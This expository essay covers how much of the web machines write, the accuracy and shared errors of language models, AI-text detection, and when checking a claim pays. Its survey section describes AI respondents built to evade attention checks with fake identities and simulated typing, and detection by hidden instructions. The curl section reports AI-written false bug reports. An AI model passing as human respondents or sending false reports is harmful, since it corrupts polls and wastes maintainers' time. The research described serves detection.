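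Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for false alarms and missed machine-written pages. This correction probably explains only part of the gap. If 32.8 per cent of English pages were machine-written, a raw share of 10 per cent would mean that Open Pangram had missed about seven in ten of them, but it missed only about three in ten when Visokay and colleagues tested it on English text known to come from models. The teams also extracted text differently and set different thresholds for flagging a page, and only one of them excluded short pages. Neither study shows how much each of these choices matters, so the share for English pages could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 33 per cent.

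The share is higher among newer pages, since older ones were written before ChatGPT existed. In the July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35 per cent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) by using the Internet Archive, which records when it first saved each page. They took monthly samples of English pages from August 2022 to May 2025, with no more than one page from any site. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35 per cent of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches the Pew figure partly by coincidence, because this study counted the new sites of a given month, while Pew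 counted everything dated after ChatGPT's release.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, which averages the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl. It estimates that 36 per cent of new articles were mainly machine-written a year after ChatGPT's release, and that the share has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Graphite left out pages that aren't articles, such as shop pages and forums. It also required each page to have a hidden tag marking it as an article. Sites often add this tag to help search engines, so the sample may lean towards sites that publish in bulk to attract visitors.

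Graphite found a plateau in the machine-written share of new articles, whereas Visokay and colleagues measured all the pages in the archive and found that growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. If half of new pages are machine-written, the share of all pages will keep rising towards half as new pages accumulate. That rise should slow, though, so a plateau in articles can't explain the faster growth. Other kinds of page may be catching up with articles, or site owners may be using models to rewrite old pages.

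### Whether most speakers are machines yet

On these figures, most web pages are not machine-written. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that in 2022 Europol, the European police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026. That forecast was far too high for text on the open web. The machine-written share has reached about half only among new English articles. If the share of English-only pages written or edited by machines kept growing at its recent rate of 10.8 points a year, it would pass half by early 2028, but the plateau Graphite found is a reason to doubt that this growth will continue.

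Even these figures overstate how often a machine is the speaker, because the 24 per cent includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. If a harbour clerk asks a model to correct the grammar of a timetable page, the clerk is still the source of the sailing times.

People also don't read pages at random. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports an earlier Graphite study, which found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles that appeared in Google Search and 82 per cent of those that appeared in ChatGPT and Perplexity. A traveller who finds the ferry page through a search engine is therefore less likely to be reading machine-written text than one who picks a new article at random.

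The web studies cover little of social media, since Common Crawl can't reach pages that require a login and many platforms block it. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million long comments posted in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. Machine-written comments were a marginal share overall but reached up to 9 per cent in some communities in some months. In the politics community the share never exceeded 1.3 per cent. They counted a comment as machine-written only when the detector was almost certain, so the true figures were probably higher, and the data are now two years old. They also found that a small fraction of users often posted most of the machine-written text.

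Bot traffic is a poor guide to how many speakers are machines. It measures how often automated programs request pages, and those programs mostly read. A search engine's crawler might visit the ferry page a thousand times a day without offering any testimony. A single program that posts false sailing times does offer testimony, and it could mislead thousands of travellers while adding almost nothing to the traffic figures.

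It is also unclear how to count machine speakers. If each model is one speaker, there are very few, and people will always be the majority. If each page or comment has its own speaker, whether machines are the majority depends on which pages and comments we count. For someone deciding whether to believe a statement on a page, the useful figure is the share of similar statements that come from machines. That share may already exceed half for a person who asks a chatbot most of her questions, but she knows that a machine is answering.

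### How often machine-written pages are wrong

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as machines wrote more of it:

1. For each website in the test, an OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out up to five factual claims that someone could check, such as dates and statistics.
2. Fifty people, whom the researchers recruited through an online service, each checked the claims from five websites. They searched for reliable evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence.
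3. The researchers calculated the share of refuted claims in each month's sample.
4. They compared this error rate with the amount of AI writing in the same month's sample.

Months with more AI writing had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation (−0.19) was not statistically significant. If there were no link, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about 27 per cent of the time (p = 0.27).

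Dolezal and colleagues surveyed about 300 American adults, most of whom expected otherwise. Seventy-five per cent leaned towards agreeing that they were encountering false information more often as AI content became more common. The published shares for this question add up to 110 per cent, so at least one is wrong. The survey and the test also measured different things. A person might encounter more falsehoods in chatbots or on social media even if the average new website were as accurate as before.

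The test was so small that it could detect only a large difference. Fifty people checking at most 25 claims each could cover no more than 1,250 claims, or about 38 for each month. If one claim in ten is false, chance alone will often move the error rate in a sample of 38 by five percentage points in either direction. If the error rate on machine-written sites had been five points higher than on other sites, the growth in AI writing from nothing to 35 per cent would have raised the overall rate by less than two points, which the test would almost certainly not have detected. But if half the claims on machine-written sites had been false, the overall rate would have risen by about 14 points, and the researchers would probably have noticed.

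Comparing months is also an indirect way to compare authors, because the accuracy of human-written sites may have changed over the same period for unrelated reasons. Claims that the checkers couldn't confirm or refute didn't count as errors, so an invented detail about an obscure business would usually not have been counted. The checkers took about 41 minutes each on average, which is less than two minutes per claim for a checker who had the full 25. The data end in May 2025, so they don't cover the models that people have used since.

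By contrast, in the newspaper study by Russell and colleagues, 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated contained false claims, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human-written.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is the share of claims that are false and the other is the share of articles with at least one false claim. If each newspaper article makes 20 checkable claims and errors fall among them at random, 41 faulty articles in 100 implies that about 2.6 per cent of claims are false, and 5 in 100 implies about 0.3 per cent. On these assumptions, the machine-written articles have about ten times as many errors, yet more than 97 per cent of their claims are true. A test like the one by Dolezal and colleagues could never detect a difference of about two points. The traveller, who needs one fact from a page, could reasonably ignore that difference, but an editor who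 wants a whole article without errors could not.

### How much the machine share matters

The reliability of a page by an unknown author is an average of the reliability of machine-written and human-written pages, weighted by how common each kind is:

R = m·r_m + (1 − m)·r_h

Here m is the share of pages machines write, r_m is the share of statements on those pages that are true, and r_h is the same share for pages people write. Suppose machines write 80 per cent of pages and are right 90 per cent of the time, while people are right 95 per cent of the time. Then R = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.91.

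The table shows the result for other shares. The calculations use an assumed accuracy of 95 per cent for people and invented accuracy figures for machines. The first two shares are close to what Visokay and colleagues found for .gov addresses and for the web as a whole, and the third is Graphite's figure for new English articles.

| Machine share of pages | Machines right 99% of the time | Machines right 90% of the time | Machines right 60% of the time |
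|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 92.9% |
| 24% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 98.2% | 91.0% | 67.0% |

The machine share alone therefore settles little. Rearranging the formula shows why:

r_h − R = m × (r_h − r_m)

The loss of reliability equals the machine share multiplied by the gap in accuracy between people and machines, so the share makes no difference if both are equally accurate. At today's share of 24 per cent, the reliability of an unknown page would fall below 90 per cent only if machines were right less than about 74 per cent of the time. Neither of the two accuracy studies suggests that machine-written pages are that bad on average.

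But an average over the whole web may be the wrong figure to use. If the traveller found the ferry page through Google, the machine share might be nearer 14 per cent than 24. The carer needs to know how accurate machine-written pages are on drug doses, and they could be much less accurate there than in general. The accuracy of human-written pages also varies. Plenty of people wrote careless pages to attract visitors before they had models to do it, and where machines have mainly replaced those writers, the gap in accuracy between human and machine pages may be small.

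### How many independent reports ten pages make

A second page adds less evidence if it tends to be wrong when the first one is. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if one page being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is, and 1 if the two are wrong in exactly the same cases.

A formula from survey statistics converts a number of correlated reports into the number of independent reports that would be worth as much. Suppose k reports are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ. If we average the reports, the variance of the error in that average (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth) is

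(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where σ² is the variance for a single report. With n independent reports it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten reports whose errors correlate at 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent reports. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent reports can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 1.25. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the same kind of limit for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

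The formula is a simplification, since real pages differ in accuracy and some pairs are more alike than others. But it shows that even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of a second opinion. At a correlation of 0.4, ten reports are worth about 2.2 independent reports.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Machine-written pages are more alike than human-written ones. Dolezal and colleagues used a program that turns each page into a list of numbers, so that pages with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.0701 for two machine-written pages and 0.0526 for other pages, a difference of 33 per cent. Both figures are low because most random pairs of pages are unrelated. The difference is only weak evidence of shared errors, since two pages can be similar just because both sell insurance.

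Giving many models the same questions is a better test of whether they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

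Part of this agreement comes from the questions. Examiners write wrong answers that look right, so people who get a question wrong also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compared the models with random guessing, not with people. But they also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Attractive wrong answers don't obviously explain this pattern. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but comparing two of them may expose a smaller share of those that remain.

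*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a person who saw only the 15 answers would not have known which model to believe. Similarly, *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small models mark answers right or wrong, and found that the best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

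Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for independent reports to nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

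Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. People's errors were more independent than the models', but not fully so. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human judges would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the set of questions.

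Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a model could be counted as wrong on them just for disagreeing with most people. But even on the clearest pairs, where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the worked example. This probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, although neither had made any particular mistake. Kohli's 0.39 is a better guide to how often models go wrong together,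 at least on the kind of question Kohli asked.

Spiro also found signs that models inherit human errors. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus tended to forecast too high or too low in much the same subject areas as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but with only five subject areas, it could be chance. Inherited error is still plausible because models learn from what people write, so a human-written page may not be fully independent of a machine-written one. Spiro found no clear evidence that models influenced the forecasters, but the test was too weak to rule it out.

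### What agreement is still worth

These studies tested models on set questions, and errors on real web pages could be more or less alike than the errors in those tests. Whether pages are independent depends on where their facts came from, which readers usually can't tell from an unsigned page. If a hundred site owners ask the same model for the time of the last ferry and publish its answer without checking it, their pages may share a single mistake. But if ten hotels each telephone the harbour and have a model write up what they hear, their pages are close to ten independent reports, even if the same model wrote them all.

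An invented example shows how much this uncertainty costs the carer. She finds the same dose on three pages, each of which has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If the pages are independent, and there are ten equally likely wrong doses that a mistaken page might give, three pages will almost never agree on the same wrong one. Their agreement makes the dose more than 99.99 per cent certain. If all three pages repeat a single source, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance stays at 90 per cent. Suppose she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. The chance that the dose is right, given that the pages agree, is then

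(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1³ × 0.1²) ≈ 0.94

The second and third pages raised her confidence from 90 to 94 per cent. Nearly all her remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the pages share a source, so a fourth or fifth page of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

In Kohli's results, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. A reader who treated nine matching answers as near-proof would therefore be badly overconfident.

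Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, but when at least one disagreed, the majority was right only 63 per cent of the time. Since models tend to agree even when they are wrong, a disagreement is a strong sign that the question needs a better source. A carer who finds two different doses, for example, has learned that she needs to check elsewhere, although she doesn't yet know which is right.

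A single report from a separate source can add more evidence than many similar ones. Ten pages with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent reports, so adding one equally accurate, independent report nearly doubles the evidence. That report might be the notice at the harbour for the traveller, or the leaflet in the medicine box for the carer, if the leaflet's dose didn't come from the same web pages.

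## Whether readers can tell and check, and when checking pays

An independent report is very useful but takes effort to get. Before calling a pharmacist, most people will look at the page and consider whether it seems right. That helps only if they can tell false statements from true ones, or at least machine-written text from human writing.

### Spotting lies

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people hear or read a mix of truths and lies and say which is which. The National Communication Association puts average accuracy at about 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50, and virtually all studies come within ten points of that average. Police officers do no better than college students, and training people to read nonverbal behaviour helps little.

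Timothy Levine, who studies communication, explains these results with truth-default theory, which holds that people mostly believe what others tell them without considering that it might be false. They start to consider it when prompted by something such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Even then they often go on believing. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine raises the possibility that the article itself is fiction, and remarks that most readers still won't seriously consider the idea. The default serves people well because most statements are honest, though it leaves them open to the occasional lie.

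Because people lean towards belief, they recognise about 61 per cent of truths but only about 47 per cent of lies, an average of 54 per cent when half the statements are lies. Levine and Hee Sun Park therefore proposed that accuracy depends on the share of statements that are true. If nine statements in ten are true, the same people will be right 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 = 59.6 per cent of the time, while somebody who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. When these people call a statement a lie, there is only about a 12 per cent chance that they are right, barely more than the 10 per cent chance that any given statement is a lie.

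Michaelian used psychological research to argue that Fricker's monitoring works no better than blind trust. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues deny that people are gullible. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argue that if listeners had believed everything, speakers would have gained so much by deceiving them that listening would have stopped being worthwhile. Since people still listen, they must filter what they hear. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and means well, and whether the statement fits what they already believe. Sperber and his colleagues compare this to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone is keeping a slight watch.

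Defenders of vigilance can say that the experiments remove most of what vigilance relies on. The speakers are strangers, the listener can't ask questions or look anything up, and little depends on the answer. Outside the laboratory, people often catch lies through documents, physical evidence or other people's accounts, sometimes long afterwards. Levine accepts this too, so the two sides differ mainly over whether listeners are always slightly watchful or only become watchful once something has made them suspicious.

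Neither account is very reassuring for someone reading an unsigned page, who has no speaker to watch. In some experiments, people distinguished lies from truths quite well when they judged only by how detailed a statement was, but a model can produce as much detail as anyone asks for.

### Spotting machine-written text

Readers who can't judge whether a page is true may instead try to judge whether a machine wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, summarises tests of how well people do this. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people trying to identify machine-written descriptions of a person were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Training raised accuracy to only about 55 per cent, even with text from GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. With poems, readers did slightly worse than chance, and they rated the machine's poems higher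 for rhythm and beauty. The study also notes that people who use language models for writing every day identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the wording that gave it away. The reliability of an accusation in a book review therefore depends largely on the reviewer's experience with these models, which other shoppers can't see.

Software does far better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading language models about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections and asked who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the wholly machine-written texts, as did the detector Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Language models have only recently become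 this accurate. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 55 per cent at judging who wrote the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94.

Mixed authorship is still the hardest case. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 judged the prose correctly 81 per cent of the time. Desai and colleagues also asked the models who came up with a text's ideas, meaning its claims, events and organisation, and Fable 5.2 answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time. The source of the ideas is closer to what the traveller wants to know. But the documents averaged 751 words, and a ferry page may have only thirty.

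The models could sometimes even name the human author. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users, with no web access and no list of candidates. This depends on the model having seen a lot of the person's writing. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, couldn't name the writer of any of 91 stories by people unfamiliar to it. A reader could use this ability to find out whose record to consult, but an employer could also use it to find out which nurse had complained.

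### What a detector's flag is worth

A false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand would make a flag nearly conclusive, but detectors do worse on ordinary web pages than on tidy test collections. Bestvater and colleagues' survey of web pages lets us estimate how much worse. Hardly any pages from before ChatGPT's release could have been written with a chatbot, so nearly all the detector's flags on those pages were probably false alarms. If the detector still makes such mistakes as often, dividing the old flag rate by today's gives roughly the share of today's flags that are wrong.

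| Web address | Flagged before ChatGPT | Flagged in early 2026 | Flags that may be false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | about a tenth |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | about a sixth |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | about half |

The detector raised fewer false alarms on university pages, but so few of those pages are machine-written that false alarms make up a much larger share of the flags there. A traveller checking a ferry page with a .com address can be fairly confident in a flag, but for a carer checking a university hospital's page about a drug, a flag is little more reliable than a coin toss.

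These figures are rough. The early 2026 sample had only 1,571 .edu pages, of which the detector flagged about 16. Some programs could write web text before ChatGPT, so a few of the early flags may have been correct. But people may have picked up phrases from chatbots since then, which would make false alarms more common. The figure of about 1 per cent is far higher than Desai and colleagues' one in ten thousand, probably because Bestvater and colleagues used a different version of Pangram's detector and because Desai and colleagues left out messy material that is common on the web, such as machine-translated spam.

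Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a machine wrote a page. Suppose machine-written pages are right 90 per cent of the time and human-written ones 95 per cent. A traveller reading a page of ferry times should then be 90 per cent confident in it if he knows a machine wrote it, and 95 per cent confident if he knows a person did. No detector could change his confidence in the sailing time by more than those five points, and he would learn more by looking for a date on the page.

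### When a check is worth its cost

Checking the claim itself avoids the question of authorship altogether, but it takes time. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, L the loss from believing it if it is false, and c the cost of a sound check, meaning one that always gives the right answer. A reader who simply accepts the claim loses (1 − p)L on average. A reader who checks pays c and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore the better choice when

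(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/L. If a false belief costs 10 and a check costs 1, the switch comes at p = 0.9. Above that the reader should accept the claim, and below it he should check.

Suppose a night in a hotel would cost the traveller €100 and the walk to the harbour takes €5 worth of his time, so his switching point is 0.95. Suppose also that people's pages are right 95 per cent of the time and machines write 24 per cent of pages. If machines are right 99 per cent of the time, an unknown page is right 96 per cent of the time, and he should trust it. If machines are right 90 per cent of the time, the figure for an unknown page drops to just under 94 per cent, and he should walk to the harbour.

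Suppose the carer would pay €10,000 to avoid the harm from a wrong dose, and a call to the pharmacist costs her €5. (Any price for an injury is artificial, but a higher one would strengthen the result.) Her switching point is then 0.9995, and no unsigned page deserves that much confidence, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Finding three pages that agreed left her about 94 per cent sure, so if she skipped the call she would be accepting an expected loss of €600 to save €5.

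At the other extreme, a reader should never spend €5 checking a claim that would cost €1 if wrong. The spread of machine-written text therefore makes the least difference to trivial claims, which aren't worth checking, and to dangerous ones, which people should have been checking anyway. It matters most for claims like the ferry time, where a change of a few points in reliability can determine whether checking is worthwhile.

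The rule depends on p, which readers don't know. They can estimate it by checking some claims at random and counting the errors, but a useful estimate can take many checks. If a traveller checks 20 sailing times on a site and finds them all correct, the site could still be wrong up to 14 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that a site met the carer's standard of 0.9995, someone would have to check about 6,000 doses and find no mistakes. A regulator or a large hospital could do that, but nobody could do it at home. When the stakes are high, the reductionist's appeal to a good track record therefore works only if an institution has compiled the record.

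### Handing the check to an AI

Asking a chatbot whether a claim is true takes a few seconds, so c becomes very small. But the rule assumed a check that never fails. If a check catches only a share d of false claims, it saves d(1 − p)L, and it pays when

d(1 − p)L > c

With L = 10, a check that costs 0.1 and catches half of all falsehoods is worth making whenever p is below 0.98, while a perfect check that costs 1 is worth making only when p is below 0.9. So people should ask chatbots about many things they wouldn't bother to look up. But the falsehoods the chatbot misses still do damage. The carer who asks a chatbot and gets a reassuring answer faces an expected loss of about €300, so she should still make the call. A chatbot that searches the web might catch even fewer errors if it finds the same three pages she did.

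The effect on the person asking matters too. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. Each session had the same steps:

1. Participants looked at four news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether they were real or fake.
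2. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search Google and that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Then they judged the items again.
3. They judged new items without help.

With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Over the month, 27 per cent of participants moved from scepticism about the chatbot to confidence in it. They often said it had taught them to spot fakes, but the group's unaided scores showed no such improvement.

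The evidence that people lost skill is weaker than the 15-point figure suggests. At the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. The larger drop may have occurred because people were tired by the end of a session or still half-expected the chatbot to catch the fakes. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of AI help from boredom with the task. The study does show fairly well that a month of being corrected by a chatbot did not teach people to manage without one.

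The chatbot also had an advantage over real ones, because Rani and colleagues tested it on 55 news items beforehand and removed the 6 it got wrong. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues left the errors in. They showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of whom also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it also called 4 of the 20 true ones false and was unsure about 13 more. People who saw its verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans improved discernment by 18 points. Belief in a true headline fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly called it false, and belief in a false headline rose by 9 points when ChatGPT was unsure about it.

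That model is now very old, and its successors can look up recent news, which would remove much of the uncertainty. The experiment is still a useful warning, because people seem to have taken "I don't know" as mild support. A check can do harm that way even when it contains no false statement.

### When checking costs more than writing

Unlike the traveller, an organisation that invites reports from the public can't choose how many to check, because any report might be the one that matters. The volunteers who maintain curl have had this problem acutely. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and many online services, so a security flaw in it could affect a very large number of people. For years the project paid rewards, known as bug bounties, to anyone who reported a real flaw.

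During 2025 people began to send the curl project large numbers of plausible, AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Each took minutes to write, but an expert needed much longer to show that it was wrong. LWN describes several remedies tried by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. He added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people admitted it for only three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

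In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg wrote that the junk reports had stopped. Almost every report now involved AI, and most were very good. Maintainers were confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of junk, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), the project was receiving more than one a day, four or five times as many as in 2024. It refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, a holiday Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

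So better reports didn't solve the problem. At a confirmation rate of 15 per cent, the maintainers still have to examine six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and twice as many reports means twice the work for a volunteer, however good the reports are. They also can't believe reports without checking them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg goes through 45 findings from an AI scan of the code. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining one had the matter backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

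The more promising remedies make the sender do more of the work. Stenberg asks reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw when run. The maintainers can then test the claim without trusting the person or machine that made it, which lowers c for them. In October the project also began sending reports of less serious flaws to a public page where anyone can help assess them. Most testimony can't include anything like a reproducer. A ferry page could come close by linking to the harbour's timetable, but nobody can attach a quick test to the claim that a dose is safe.

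### Machines that answer surveys

Who is speaking matters a great deal in opinion research, because a survey answer about whether someone approves of the president is useful only if a person holds that opinion. A machine's answer isn't false in the way a wrong sailing time is, because there was no opinion to misreport. Researchers have nothing to check the answers against, so they check the respondents instead, with puzzles and instructions that catch careless people and simple bots.

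Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that got past these checks. The program gave a language model an invented identity, with an age, income, education and home state, and a memory of its previous answers. It typed one key at a time and made occasional spelling mistakes. In 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks, it failed 10. Some researchers set tasks that are easy for a model and hard for a person, such as reciting the US Constitution, and it nearly always answered that it couldn't do them. Westwood also examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election, each with about 1,600 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, all favouring the same candidate, would have been enough to change who was ahead.

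Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than remaining on a commercial survey panel. The better panels track each member's identity, devices and past answers, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood did not release the program's code. Two of them have ties to Prolific, which runs such a panel, but their distinction is fair, because Westwood showed that a machine can pass for a respondent but did not show that many do.

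Estimates of AI use in online surveys vary with the platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies but 16 per cent from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used different tests and found higher rates. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. When 211 people took the same tests in person, 2.4 per cent failed. A good part of the failures on Prolific may therefore be false alarms, as with the flags on university pages, but hardly any of those on Mechanical Turk can be. Some people may also have failed because they pasted in answers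 from a chatbot.

The most effective of these tests looked at how respondents typed. Another hid an instruction in transparent text that only a program would read. Together the tests caught every agent that ran without human help and whose designer didn't know what the tests were. An agent whose designer had seen the tests and could practise on them was never caught, although it cost $6.23 a survey to run and the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find that loss somewhat reassuring because it rules out profit, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to change a poll. Submitting 52 answers would cost about $324, and the harder part would be getting the panel to accept 52 accounts.

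## What general doubt costs

A reader who cannot check a claim or tell who wrote it can still decide to believe less of everything. That protects him from some false statements, but he will also reject true ones.

### Counting the rejected truths

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated 1,000 people who come across news items. About 5 per cent of the items are misinformation, meaning news from sources that regularly publish false or misleading stories. People accept 60 per cent of the reliable items and 30 per cent of the misinformation. The model scores the result by subtracting the misinformation people accept from the reliable news they accept:

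S = 100 × [(1 − q)a − qb]

Here q is the share of items that are misinformation, a is the rate at which people accept reliable news, and b is the rate at which they accept misinformation. The starting score is 100 × (0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.3) = 55.5.

If people stopped believing misinformation altogether, the score would rise by 1.5 points. If they accepted 62 per cent of reliable news instead of 60, it would rise by 1.9. So a campaign that ended all belief in false news, but also cost true news two percentage points of acceptance, would leave the public slightly worse off than before. (In the simulation itself, a rise of one percentage point was enough to match the end of all belief in misinformation. This is probably because acceptance varies between the simulated people, so its average never quite reaches zero.)

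These inputs are rough. The 5 per cent comes mainly from studies of news in the United States and Europe, and it leaves out group chats and people's own posts. The acceptance rates come from experiments with hand-picked headlines, as Acerbi and colleagues explain in an appendix. But the result doesn't depend much on how much misinformation people accept. Even if they accepted 90 per cent of it, raising the acceptance of reliable news by four or five percentage points would do as much good as ending all belief in misinformation.

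The share of false news matters more. Removing all belief in it gains qb, and raising the acceptance of true news by x gains (1 − q)x, so the two are equal when x = qb/(1 − q). With b at 30 per cent, this gives:

| Share of news that is false | Rise in acceptance of true news that does as much good as ending all belief in false news |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points |
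| 25% | 10 points |
| 50% | 30 points |

If 5 per cent of news is false, almost any loss of trust in true news outweighs the benefit of fighting false news, but at 50 per cent, a campaign against false news could considerably reduce trust in true news and still be worthwhile.

### When doubting everything pays

The score treats believing a falsehood and missing a truth as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose a false belief is w times as bad as a missed truth, and that doubt lowers the acceptance of true and false statements by the same amount, d. Doubt then costs (1 − q)d in missed truths and saves wqd in false beliefs. It pays when wq > 1 − q, which is the same as

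q > 1/(1 + w)

Whether uniform doubt helps or harms does not depend on its amount, so if a little does harm, more does more harm. If believing a falsehood is as bad as missing a truth, uniform doubt helps only when more than half of all statements are false. If believing a falsehood is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent. When only 5 per cent of statements are false, it would have to be more than 19 times as bad for uniform doubt to help.

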